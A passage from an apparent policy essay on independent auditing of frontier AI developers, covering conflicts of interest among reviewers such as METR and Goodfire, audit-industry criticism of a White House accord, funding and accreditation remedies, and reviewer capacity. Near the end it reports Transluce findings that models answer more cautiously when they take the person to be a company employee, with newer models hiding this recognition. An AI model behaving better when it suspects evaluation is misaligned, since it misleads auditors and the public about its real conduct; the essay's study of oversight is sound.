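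Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair, since OpenAI's researchers are the project's main audience. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent review.

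### What professional auditors say the accord leaves out

Two people from the audit industry criticised the White House accord in November. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

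Both firms sell audits to technology companies, and stricter rules on qualifications could keep out cheaper or less conventional competitors. METR, for example, might not meet requirements designed for accounting firms. But the gap the firms describe is real. Under the accord, a company could hire the consultants who designed its safety controls to assess whether those controls work, which is almost exactly the example Desai gives.

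She also argues that neither expertise in technical evaluation nor expertise in professional auditing is enough by itself. The research groups now working inside the companies understand how models behave and how people attack them, while firms like hers mostly have expertise in testing internal controls and evidence.

### The proposed remedies and what they would cost

Accrediting auditors would stop a company from hiring an obviously unqualified firm. But an accreditor needs a standard to apply, and none yet exists for auditing safety frameworks. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might certify auditors, but it hasn't launched. Accreditation also takes time and paperwork, which a large firm can handle more easily than a nonprofit with a few dozen specialists. If the rules came too early, they could exclude the people who know most about frontier models.

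Disclosing conflicts of interest is much easier. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to say how they manage conflicts. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture would be a good first case for disclosure, because a large consulting firm may have other business with an AI developer. METR's candour about its social ties helps readers judge its reports, but disclosure doesn't remove those ties.

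Desai also recommends independent quality review, in which a second team checks the auditor's work. This would catch weak sampling and unsupported conclusions. But the second team would have to see much of the same confidential evidence, so the company would have to trust more people with its secrets. The second review would also occupy experts who could otherwise do first reviews.

A reviewer would have less reason to please a company that did not pay her. In its letter, the Forum asks for funding that would continue even after unflattering findings. Developers could pay into a common fund whose managers choose the reviewers. The developers would then lose control over whom they admit, which would worry them when the work involves their most valuable secrets. The fund would also need managers whom the largest contributors could not pressure.

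Donors already provide a partial substitute. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months this year, so it can afford to work for Anthropic without a fee. But donors have their own priorities. They may fund a study of how fast AI is improving but have little interest in whether a company filed its approvals on time.

The strongest remedy would be government examiners with a legal right to enter a developer's offices, see its records and stay on site. Anthropic could not dismiss them after a bad report. But this would require legislation, and the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well. Examiners can also grow too close to the companies they supervise. The British government's institute already has the expertise to test models, but it still depends on developers' cooperation.

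Disclosure should come first because companies could do it this month at almost no cost. Paying auditors from a common fund would do more for independence than accreditation, since accredited auditors would still depend on their clients for fees. Desai warns that any scheme must also be affordable for smaller developers. Affordability matters less for audits of safety frameworks, because the state laws cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a small company that trained a very dangerous model would need an audit as much as a large one.

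### Whether there are enough reviewers

Few organisations have shown that they can do this work. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio, Accenture, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute have all recently worked with Anthropic or OpenAI. METR has worked with both, and has published far more reviews of company risk reports than the others. If METR misunderstood a type of risk, the mistake could affect its reviews of both companies.

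METR's study of Anthropic's research speed gives a rough idea of the effort needed. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. At that rate, studying four such questions a year at each of the accord's six signatories would take about 660 person-weeks, or around 14 people working full time.

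Fourteen people is not many, and the harder problem is finding reviewers with the right skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. People who could fill those roles can earn far more elsewhere. His rule is probably too strict for a compliance audit, since an auditor can check whether a biological test took place without being able to design one, but it is right for judging how good the test was.

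Reviewers must also protect the information they see, and small organisations are tempting targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. A nonprofit that holds notes on several developers' weaknesses may need security close to that of the developers, which would raise the cost of each review.

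Even a well-staffed reviewer has difficulty keeping pace with new models. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November, but the review covered models that existed on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. By then METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice its former rate, it made roughly as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it used to make in thirty-two.

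Testing a single model before release is quicker, but Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that models change their behaviour depending on who they think they are talking to. In Transluce's August experiment, the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took to be AI company employees. Newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. A model could easily mistake a reviewer on a company laptop for an employee, and might behave better than it does with the public.

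Compliance audits are less exposed to both problems, and firms that already audit security could do much of that work if they hired a few people who understand frontier models. Their first large test will probably come in 2028, when every large developer covered by Illinois's law will need an auditor.
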